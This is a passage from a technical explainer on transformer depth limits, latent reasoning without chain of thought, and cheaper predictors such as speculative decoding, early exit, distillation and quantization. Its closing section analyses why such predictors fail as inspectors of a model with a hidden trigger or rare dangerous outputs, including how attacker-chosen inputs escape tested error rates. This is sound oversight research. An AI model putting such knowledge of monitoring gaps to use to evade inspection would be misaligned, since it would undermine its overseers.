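- Once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it as accurately as the model does.

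The main test uses only shuffles of five cups that amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible arrangements. If all 120 arrangements were allowed, a shallow circuit could rule out half of them by counting swaps, but no similar shortcut narrows down the remaining 60. If TC0 and NC1 differ, in a slightly stronger sense than usual, the ceiling on accuracy for random lists of shuffles is 1 in 60 plus an amount that vanishes as the lists get longer.

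He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch. Models that wrote out every intermediate arrangement answered correctly on lists of every tested length up to 128 shuffles. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the written arrangements, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

Other networks had to answer without a chain. In training, they received the correct arrangement after every shuffle as a label, but they never read those labels as input. How far they could follow a list depended on the number of layers:

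| Layers | Shuffles tracked with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Doubling the number of layers multiplied this length by slightly less than four. If a network applied a fixed number of shuffles per layer, doubling the layers would only double the length, whereas if it combined shuffles in pairs, the length could be squared. Three network sizes are too few to establish the trend, and other training methods might reach greater lengths with the same number of layers.

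The theorems explain only part of these results, although He and colleagues say the two match exactly. Networks trained with a chain of thought also did no better than guessing when they had to answer without it on lists of eight shuffles, which a four-layer network can handle in one pass. The same happened with shuffles that all commute, where the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. These networks failed because they had learned to depend on the chain, and other weights would have let them answer in one pass.

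In another of their tests, four-layer networks that wrote down only every second arrangement never did better than guessing, although each step required combining just two shuffles. The depth theorem can't explain this failure either, since networks of that size can track about 30 shuffles in one pass.

One control task shows what a network learned instead of the full rule. It combines even shuffles of four cups with a five-position dial, again giving 60 possible states. Shallow circuits can solve this task at every length, yet four-layer networks that answered without a chain of thought were right only 25% of the time on lists of 64 and 128 items.

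The networks had learned to keep two totals, one modulo 3 for the cups and one modulo 5 for the dial. Together, the totals narrow the 60 states to four candidates, and the networks guessed among those. They identified the correct set of four at least 99.9% of the time. For a list of 128 items, a program could find the same four candidates with about 256 additions, but it couldn't predict which one the network would output.

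Even a function that a shallow circuit can compute can be hard to learn from final answers alone. With enough precision, one pass can compute whether a list of shuffles amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps, which is a parity. He and colleagues trained networks to predict this single bit with only the final answer as a label, and accuracy stayed at 48% to 50% on lists of 16 to 64 shuffles.

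### Reasoning models with their chains removed

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing the even shuffles as rotations of an object. With a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. With filler in place of the chain of thought, no model was right more than 3% of the time.

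The models did just as badly on the commuting control task, where He and colleagues had expected almost no loss because the ceiling is 100%. The ceiling is the best accuracy a shallow circuit could reach, and a model trained to reason in writing may do much worse.

The highest accuracy a transformer can reach on mathematics benchmarks in one pass is unknown. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and Qwen3-32B by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These models still scored 13% to 33% without written steps, but a different model might score higher in one pass.

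Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. Given only the first half of its chain on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition, Qwen3-32B was right 33% of the time. The correct answer already appeared in 38% of those shortened chains, so the model rarely completed the missing reasoning in its final passes.

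### Frontier models without written reasoning

Frontier models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reported that filler tokens did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Ryan Greenblatt, December 2025) found that filler tokens do help newer models.

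Greenblatt required each model to give its answer immediately. One set of problems consisted of nested arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. Repeating the problem ten times in the prompt helped only the stronger models:

| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
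| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the answer. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well, which suggests that the model uses the extra positions and not their content. On the arithmetic problems, however, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%.

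These gains fit the theorems about padding, which adds room for parallel work but no depth. The arithmetic results are also within the limits on a single pass. Multiplication can act as AND and subtraction from 1 as NOT, so evaluating expressions of unlimited size is at least as hard as evaluating logical formulas, but an expression with eight numbers is far too small for this to matter. Writing out a number can take several tokens, and so several passes, but a fixed number of passes stays within TC0.

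Questions that chain facts together test serial steps more directly. One of Greenblatt's examples asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall the age before it can look up the element. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested such questions with two to four steps:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
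|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, counting to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, counting to 300 | 60% | 34% |

Without the counting, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its interface doesn't let users switch off reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. But when Greenblatt put a table of the possible answers for each step in the prompt and repeated it, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step questions. The failure on four steps therefore can't be due to a limit on how many lookups fit in one pass, and at least part of the difficulty is in retrieving facts from the weights in the right order.

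How a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them in one pass. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The number of layers was the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

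By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the competition problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes, if the prompt repeated each problem five times. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, at 8 to 60 minutes, and probably 15 to 40. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The comparison between the two models is rough because they faced different tasks. The estimate for Astra is also less certain because it scored close to the maximum on its test suite.

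Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that seem to need many serial steps, including chained lookups and puzzles, so the earlier models' failures were not evidence of a limit on transformers in general. We can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from extra layers and how much from better training.

A model that answers correctly is easier to predict. An ordinary calculator can solve one of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems in at most seven operations, and its result matches Opus 4.5's answer about 60% of the time when the prompt repeats the problem. The calculator can't predict the model's answers the other 40% of the time, because that would take a rule for the model's mistakes, like the rule the tree-voting network follows when it counts 1s. Greenblatt lists how models do mathematics in a single pass as a question for future work.

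## Measurements of cheaper predictors in working systems

Engineers who run language models look for ways to get the same output as a full pass with less computation. Their methods save a lot of computation on ordinary text. The results differ from the full pass mostly on tokens where the model gives several options similar probabilities, and on inputs unlike those the engineers tuned the method for. These savings are consistent with the worst-case bounds on attention, which concern the hardest prompts.

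### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding pairs a large model with a cheap drafter, often a much smaller model. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, describes one round:

1. The drafter writes g tokens one after another and records the probabilities it gave to every possible token.
2. The large model processes all g tokens in one pass. It can do this in parallel because the text at each position is already there. The pass gives the large model's own probabilities at each drafted position and at the one after.
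3. The program goes through the draft in order. If the large model gives a token probability p and the drafter gave it q, the program keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft. It picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates higher than the drafter did, in proportion to the difference. If it rejects nothing, it adds one extra token from the large model's last set of probabilities.

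This procedure leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Suppose the large model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 20%, while the drafter gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The drafter proposes "cat" 70% of the time and the program keeps five in seven of those proposals, so "cat" comes out 50% of the time. The program keeps every "dog" and "fox" the drafter proposes, which gives "dog" 20% and "fox" 10%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program rejects "cat" and picks "dog" or "fox" with equal probability, because the large model gives each 10 percentage points more than the drafter does. This brings "dog" to 30% and "fox" to 20%.

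The program keeps 80% of the drafted tokens in this example. If it always takes the top-scoring token instead of picking at random, it keeps a drafted token only when both models give that token the highest score. The acceptance rate then measures how often the drafter predicts the top token from the large model's pass.

Suppose the program accepts each drafted token with probability a, provided it accepted the ones before. The i-th token survives only if the program accepts the first i tokens, which has probability aⁱ. Every round also yields one token from the large model itself, so the expected number of tokens per check is

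1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a).

Multiplying the sum by 1 − a cancels every term except the first and last, which gives the formula on the right. With a = 0.8 and g = 4, the terms 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and 0.4096 add up to about 3.4 tokens per check. Writing a long text then takes about 30% as many sequential large-model passes as generating one token per pass.

However, the total arithmetic increases. Each check in this example processes five positions (the last token of the existing text and four drafted tokens) and yields 3.4 tokens on average, so the large model does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as in ordinary decoding. The drafter's arithmetic adds to this. The large model can never do less arithmetic per token than in ordinary decoding, because a check can't yield more tokens than the positions it processes. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative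 Decoding* (2022) calculates that with five drafted tokens and a = 0.8, decoding is up to 3.69 times as fast and takes 1.63 times the operations, ignoring the drafter's time and arithmetic.

The method still saves time because a chip serving one user spends most of each pass fetching weights from memory, and it fetches them only once whether the pass processes one position or five.

### How often drafters are right

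*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds of drafter in vLLM, an inference program that companies use in production. A pass of a 1-billion-parameter drafter took about an eighth as long as a pass of a 70-billion-parameter model. For a 0.6-billion drafter and an 8-billion model, the ratio was about three eighths. At a = 0.8 and g = 4, these ratios would give speed-ups of about 2.2 and 1.3. The same level of agreement therefore saves much less time when the model being predicted is smaller.

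The speed-up also shrinks when many users share the chip, because less spare capacity is left for checking. For one drafter on school mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 1.73 to 1.21 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 128. Checking by the large model took between 42% and 95% of the running time across their tests. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a speed-up of more than 2.5 for a single request, but a slowdown with more than 32 simultaneous requests. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), by Meta's engineers, reports speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.0 under heavy load. Three of the five set-ups that Chordiya tried on a laptop were slower than ordinary decoding. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), which uses extra processors for drafting, reports the largest gain among these papers, almost fivefold on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

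Agreement depends on the kind of text. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, tested drafters on 880 prompts in 11 categories. They work for NVIDIA, which developed two of the drafters they tested. With three drafted tokens, a perfect drafter would yield four tokens per check:

| Kind of text | Llama 3.3 70B with a separate 1B drafter | Llama 3.3 70B with EAGLE3 | Qwen3-Next with its built-in drafter |
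|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.72 | 3.00 | 3.34 |
| Mathematics | 2.43 | 2.45 | 3.13 |
| Multilingual | 2.59 | 1.71 | 3.19 |
| Roleplay | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.09 |

Code is predictable because much of it follows from the preceding text, while a roleplay reply can continue in many ways. EAGLE3 predicts multilingual text poorly, partly because it saves time by choosing only from a reduced vocabulary, typically 32,000 tokens. About 22% of the tokens that the large model generates in the multilingual category are not in that vocabulary.

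EAGLE3 and the built-in drafters also take in vectors that the large model computed for earlier tokens, so their accuracy doesn't show that a small network could replace the large one. Meta's drafters use these vectors too, and with only three layers they yield 2.75 to 2.94 tokens per check out of a possible four. Meta trained each of them on roughly 96 billion tokens. A small model without these vectors does worse. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 57% on chat, 54% on code and 52% on mathematics for a 1-billion-parameter drafter paired with a 7-billion-parameter model.

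Accuracy also falls as a drafter predicts more tokens without a new pass from the large model. On difficult science questions, GLM-4.5-Air's built-in drafter had acceptance rates of 92%, 68% and 38% for the first, second and third drafted tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the released weights, which include only a module trained to predict the first drafted token. The yield formula assumes equal acceptance at every position, so it overstates the yield of long drafts.

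The n-gram method drafts tokens without a neural network. It looks for an earlier place in the text where the last few tokens also occurred and proposes whatever followed them there. This search takes less than 2% of the running time. It usually finds little, but when a programmer asks for a small change to a file, most of the output repeats the input, and the program sometimes accepts more than 15 proposed tokens in a row. On requests with a lot of repetition, the n-gram method beat the EAGLE drafters.

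"The same output as the large model" is slightly ambiguous. Chordiya found that processing a token in a group of five instead of alone shifted scores by up to about 0.1 on one system, because the arithmetic rounds differently. A shift like this can change the top choice when two tokens are nearly tied. *SpecPilot* (2026) therefore calls a system lossless if it differs from ordinary decoding only at near-ties. A low-precision check isn't lossless by this definition, because it can change tokens far from a tie.

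Some systems relax the check on purpose. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) reports that one widely used program accepts a drafted token if the large model's probability for it is above a set fraction of the top token's. Another method has a small verifier judge the draft and runs the large model only when the verifier rejects it. This can reduce the total work, but nothing catches the verifier's mistakes.

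### Stopping before the last layer

Each layer adds to a running sum, so a program can apply the network's final matrix to the sum at any layer and get the token the network would predict at that point. Researchers call this the logit lens. If the prediction has stopped changing from layer to layer, the program can skip the remaining layers, a method called early exit.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how much this could save in models that nobody had trained for it. They used an ideal exit rule that already knew how similar each layer's scores were to the final ones, which a real program can't know without finishing the pass. They then looked for the largest share of layers the rule could skip while keeping accuracy within five percentage points:

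| Model | Layers skipped on general knowledge questions | Layers skipped on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

In most of the newer models, the intermediate predictions don't resemble the final ones until near the last layer. Checkpoints of the open model Pythia show this pattern developing during training, so longer training seems to remove the redundancy that early exit depends on. Instruction tuning reduces this redundancy further, and larger models tend to have more of it.

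*Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) tested three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters that were trained for early exit with LayerSkip, a method that teaches early layers to make usable predictions. The program decides whether to exit by the margin between the leading candidate tokens. On news summaries, 58% to 88% of tokens could exit between a quarter and three eighths of the way through the layers, with the threshold set so that about 1% of those tokens would differ from the full model's. For exits beyond a quarter of the depth, the margin was larger for a randomly chosen token that matched the full model's than for one that didn't in 79% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model and task.

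At a disagreement rate of 1% per token, a 100-token text in which every token exited early would match all of the full model's choices only about 37% of the time, if disagreements were independent. In the tests, each prediction continued the full model's own text, but a program running on its own would continue from its own output, including any earlier mistakes.

Small errors can also increase running time. *LiteStage* (2025) skipped parts of layers in small models that reason in several stages. Up to a point, skipping barely changed accuracy or output length. Beyond that point, each token took less time to generate, but the models wrote longer answers, so the total time stopped falling and sometimes rose.

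### Whether models use their depth

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) removed one layer at a time from language models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. These outputs changed a lot when the removed layer was in the first half of the model and little when it was in the second half, though the prediction for the current token changed about as much in both cases.

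Csordás and colleagues then removed layers only for the earlier part of a text and looked at the predictions for the rest. Removing layers in the second half of the model hardly changed those predictions, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens results fit this account, because the middle layers' predictions begin to approach the final ones at about the halfway point.

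The adjustments matter to the output, so a predictor can't halve the computation just by leaving them out. If late layers barely depend on each other, running several of them in parallel might work, which would reduce the number of serial steps but not the total computation.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that the models they tested use more layers on harder problems, whether these were competition problems of rising difficulty or questions that chain more facts together. However, the main measurements used only ten school mathematics problems, and the difficulty test used only 20 examples per level. The result also may not hold for other transformers. Small transformers that the team trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation, and newer models answer chained questions in one pass much better than 2024 models did.

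A separate test used one matrix for each pair of layers to try to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of an independently trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar processing over more layers, which may help explain why small drafters do as well as they do.

### Training a smaller copy

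Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce a large teacher's output probabilities. A student with a tenth of the parameters does about a tenth of the computation per token, apart from attention. Meta trained its drafters this way and found that adding a second and third layer helped, raising the yield for one model from 2.63 to 2.87 tokens per check, while further layers added little.

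*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that predicts a student's loss, meaning how badly it predicts real text on average, before training. Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses and the student's training budget stays below a threshold that depends on the student's size. With enough data and computation, ordinary training does as well. Having a teacher to copy therefore means a good small model takes less computation to train, but it doesn't let the student get past the limits of its size.

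Loss is an average over text, so it can't show where a student and its teacher disagree. Two students with the same loss could differ from the teacher on entirely different inputs. A student also learns only from the texts in its training set, and these contain no evidence of behaviour that the teacher never showed there.

### Weights with fewer bits

Engineers often quantize a network by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8, 4 or fewer. Four-bit weights take about a quarter of the memory, so the chip fetches them faster. The number of multiplications stays the same, but simpler hardware can do each one. Unlike distillation, quantization starts from the network's own weights and needs little or no training.

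Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually preserves its accuracy. On a test of social bias, *QuantiBias* (2026) found that one measure of a model's behaviour changed by at most 3 percentage points at 4 bits and above, but dropped by 30.5 points at about 1 bit. A quantized copy can match the original's accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If its 4-bit copy gets 50 of those wrong and 50 others right, both score 80%, but at least 100 of their answers differ. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) therefore measures how much the two models' sets of correct answers overlap.

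*G²PTQ* (2026) recommends a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives a token probability p and the copy gives it q, the divergence is the average of log(p/q) over all tokens, weighted by p. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added random noise to the weights of six models and found that accuracy held as long as the divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell sooner on mathematics and code than on finding facts in a long text.

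A divergence that small can still change individual tokens. Sharma calculates the smallest divergence that could replace the full model's top token with another. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 5%, the divergence must be at least 0.46. If they have 40% and 35%, 0.0017 is enough. A copy that stays below 0.01 at every step will therefore keep the full model's top token when its probability is far above the others, but may well replace it when the top two are close.

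*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier findings that 4-bit rounding does the most damage on questions where the full model was already unsure, and that the rounded and full models diverge most where many next tokens are plausible. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 16-bit reasoning model with its 3-bit copy on competition mathematics. The copy hardly differed on tokens that carry out a calculation, and differed most on words that express hesitation or start a new approach. It also used these words more often, writing 1.15 for every routine mathematical token, compared with 0.57 for the full model.

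The rest of the reasoning depends on these choices, so changing a few of them can lead to a different solution. *Right On Q* (2026) reports that, for a small reasoning model with 2-bit weights, standard training methods recovered little of the model's accuracy on problems that need long solutions. The 2-bit versions often ran out of space on problems that the full model finished.

### Average agreement and rare failures

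Suppose a model handles 100 million requests and gives a dangerous answer to 100 of them. A predictor that uses less compute and matches the model 99% of the time is wrong on a million requests, and all 100 dangerous ones could be among them. Even 99.9999% agreement leaves 100 errors, enough to miss every dangerous answer, and a program that always predicts "harmless" would reach that figure without examining the model.

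To be 95% sure that a predictor disagrees with the model on fewer than one in a million inputs, an inspector has to run both on about 3 million random inputs and find no disagreement. If the model misbehaves on one in a million inputs, those 3 million full passes have a 95% chance of including at least one case, so the inspector could have tested the model directly without the predictor. Estimating the probability of rare events from the weights would avoid the need for so many passes, but the methods that do this reliably are still limited to simple random networks.

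In speculative decoding, the large model checks every token, so a drafter's mistake only slows generation. An inspector who wants to avoid running the large model has no such check. Confidence and disagreement can partly substitute for it. Early-exit programs use confidence to decide when to continue, and *One Model, Two Precisions* uses disagreement between two copies of a model to flag doubtful answers. Both signals help when a model is uncertain, but a model responding to a hidden trigger may be entirely confident, and a distilled student that was never trained on the trigger may be just as confident in the ordinary answer. A low-bit copy might preserve the hidden behaviour because it comes from the same weights, but the inspector would still have to find the trigger.

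Test results also apply only to the mix of inputs tested. If a predictor is wrong on 1% of inputs and those inputs become 50 times as common, it is wrong half the time. The measured error rate puts no limit on the error rate for inputs that could not have appeared in the test, and an attacker can choose such inputs.

Even an ordinary change in the input, such as longer text, can make a drafter much less accurate. Abramovich and colleagues trained drafters for the same large model on texts of up to 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, and accuracy fell rapidly on texts longer than those in training. Rescaling the position encoding restored much of the lost accuracy. The failure was easy to see and repair because the large model rejected the bad drafts.

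Unusual inputs don't always make a model harder to predict. When the same team filled prompts with random tokens, speculative decoding appeared 23% faster on average than on real text. This was partly because the large model often detected the noise and gave a stock reply that the drafter could predict.
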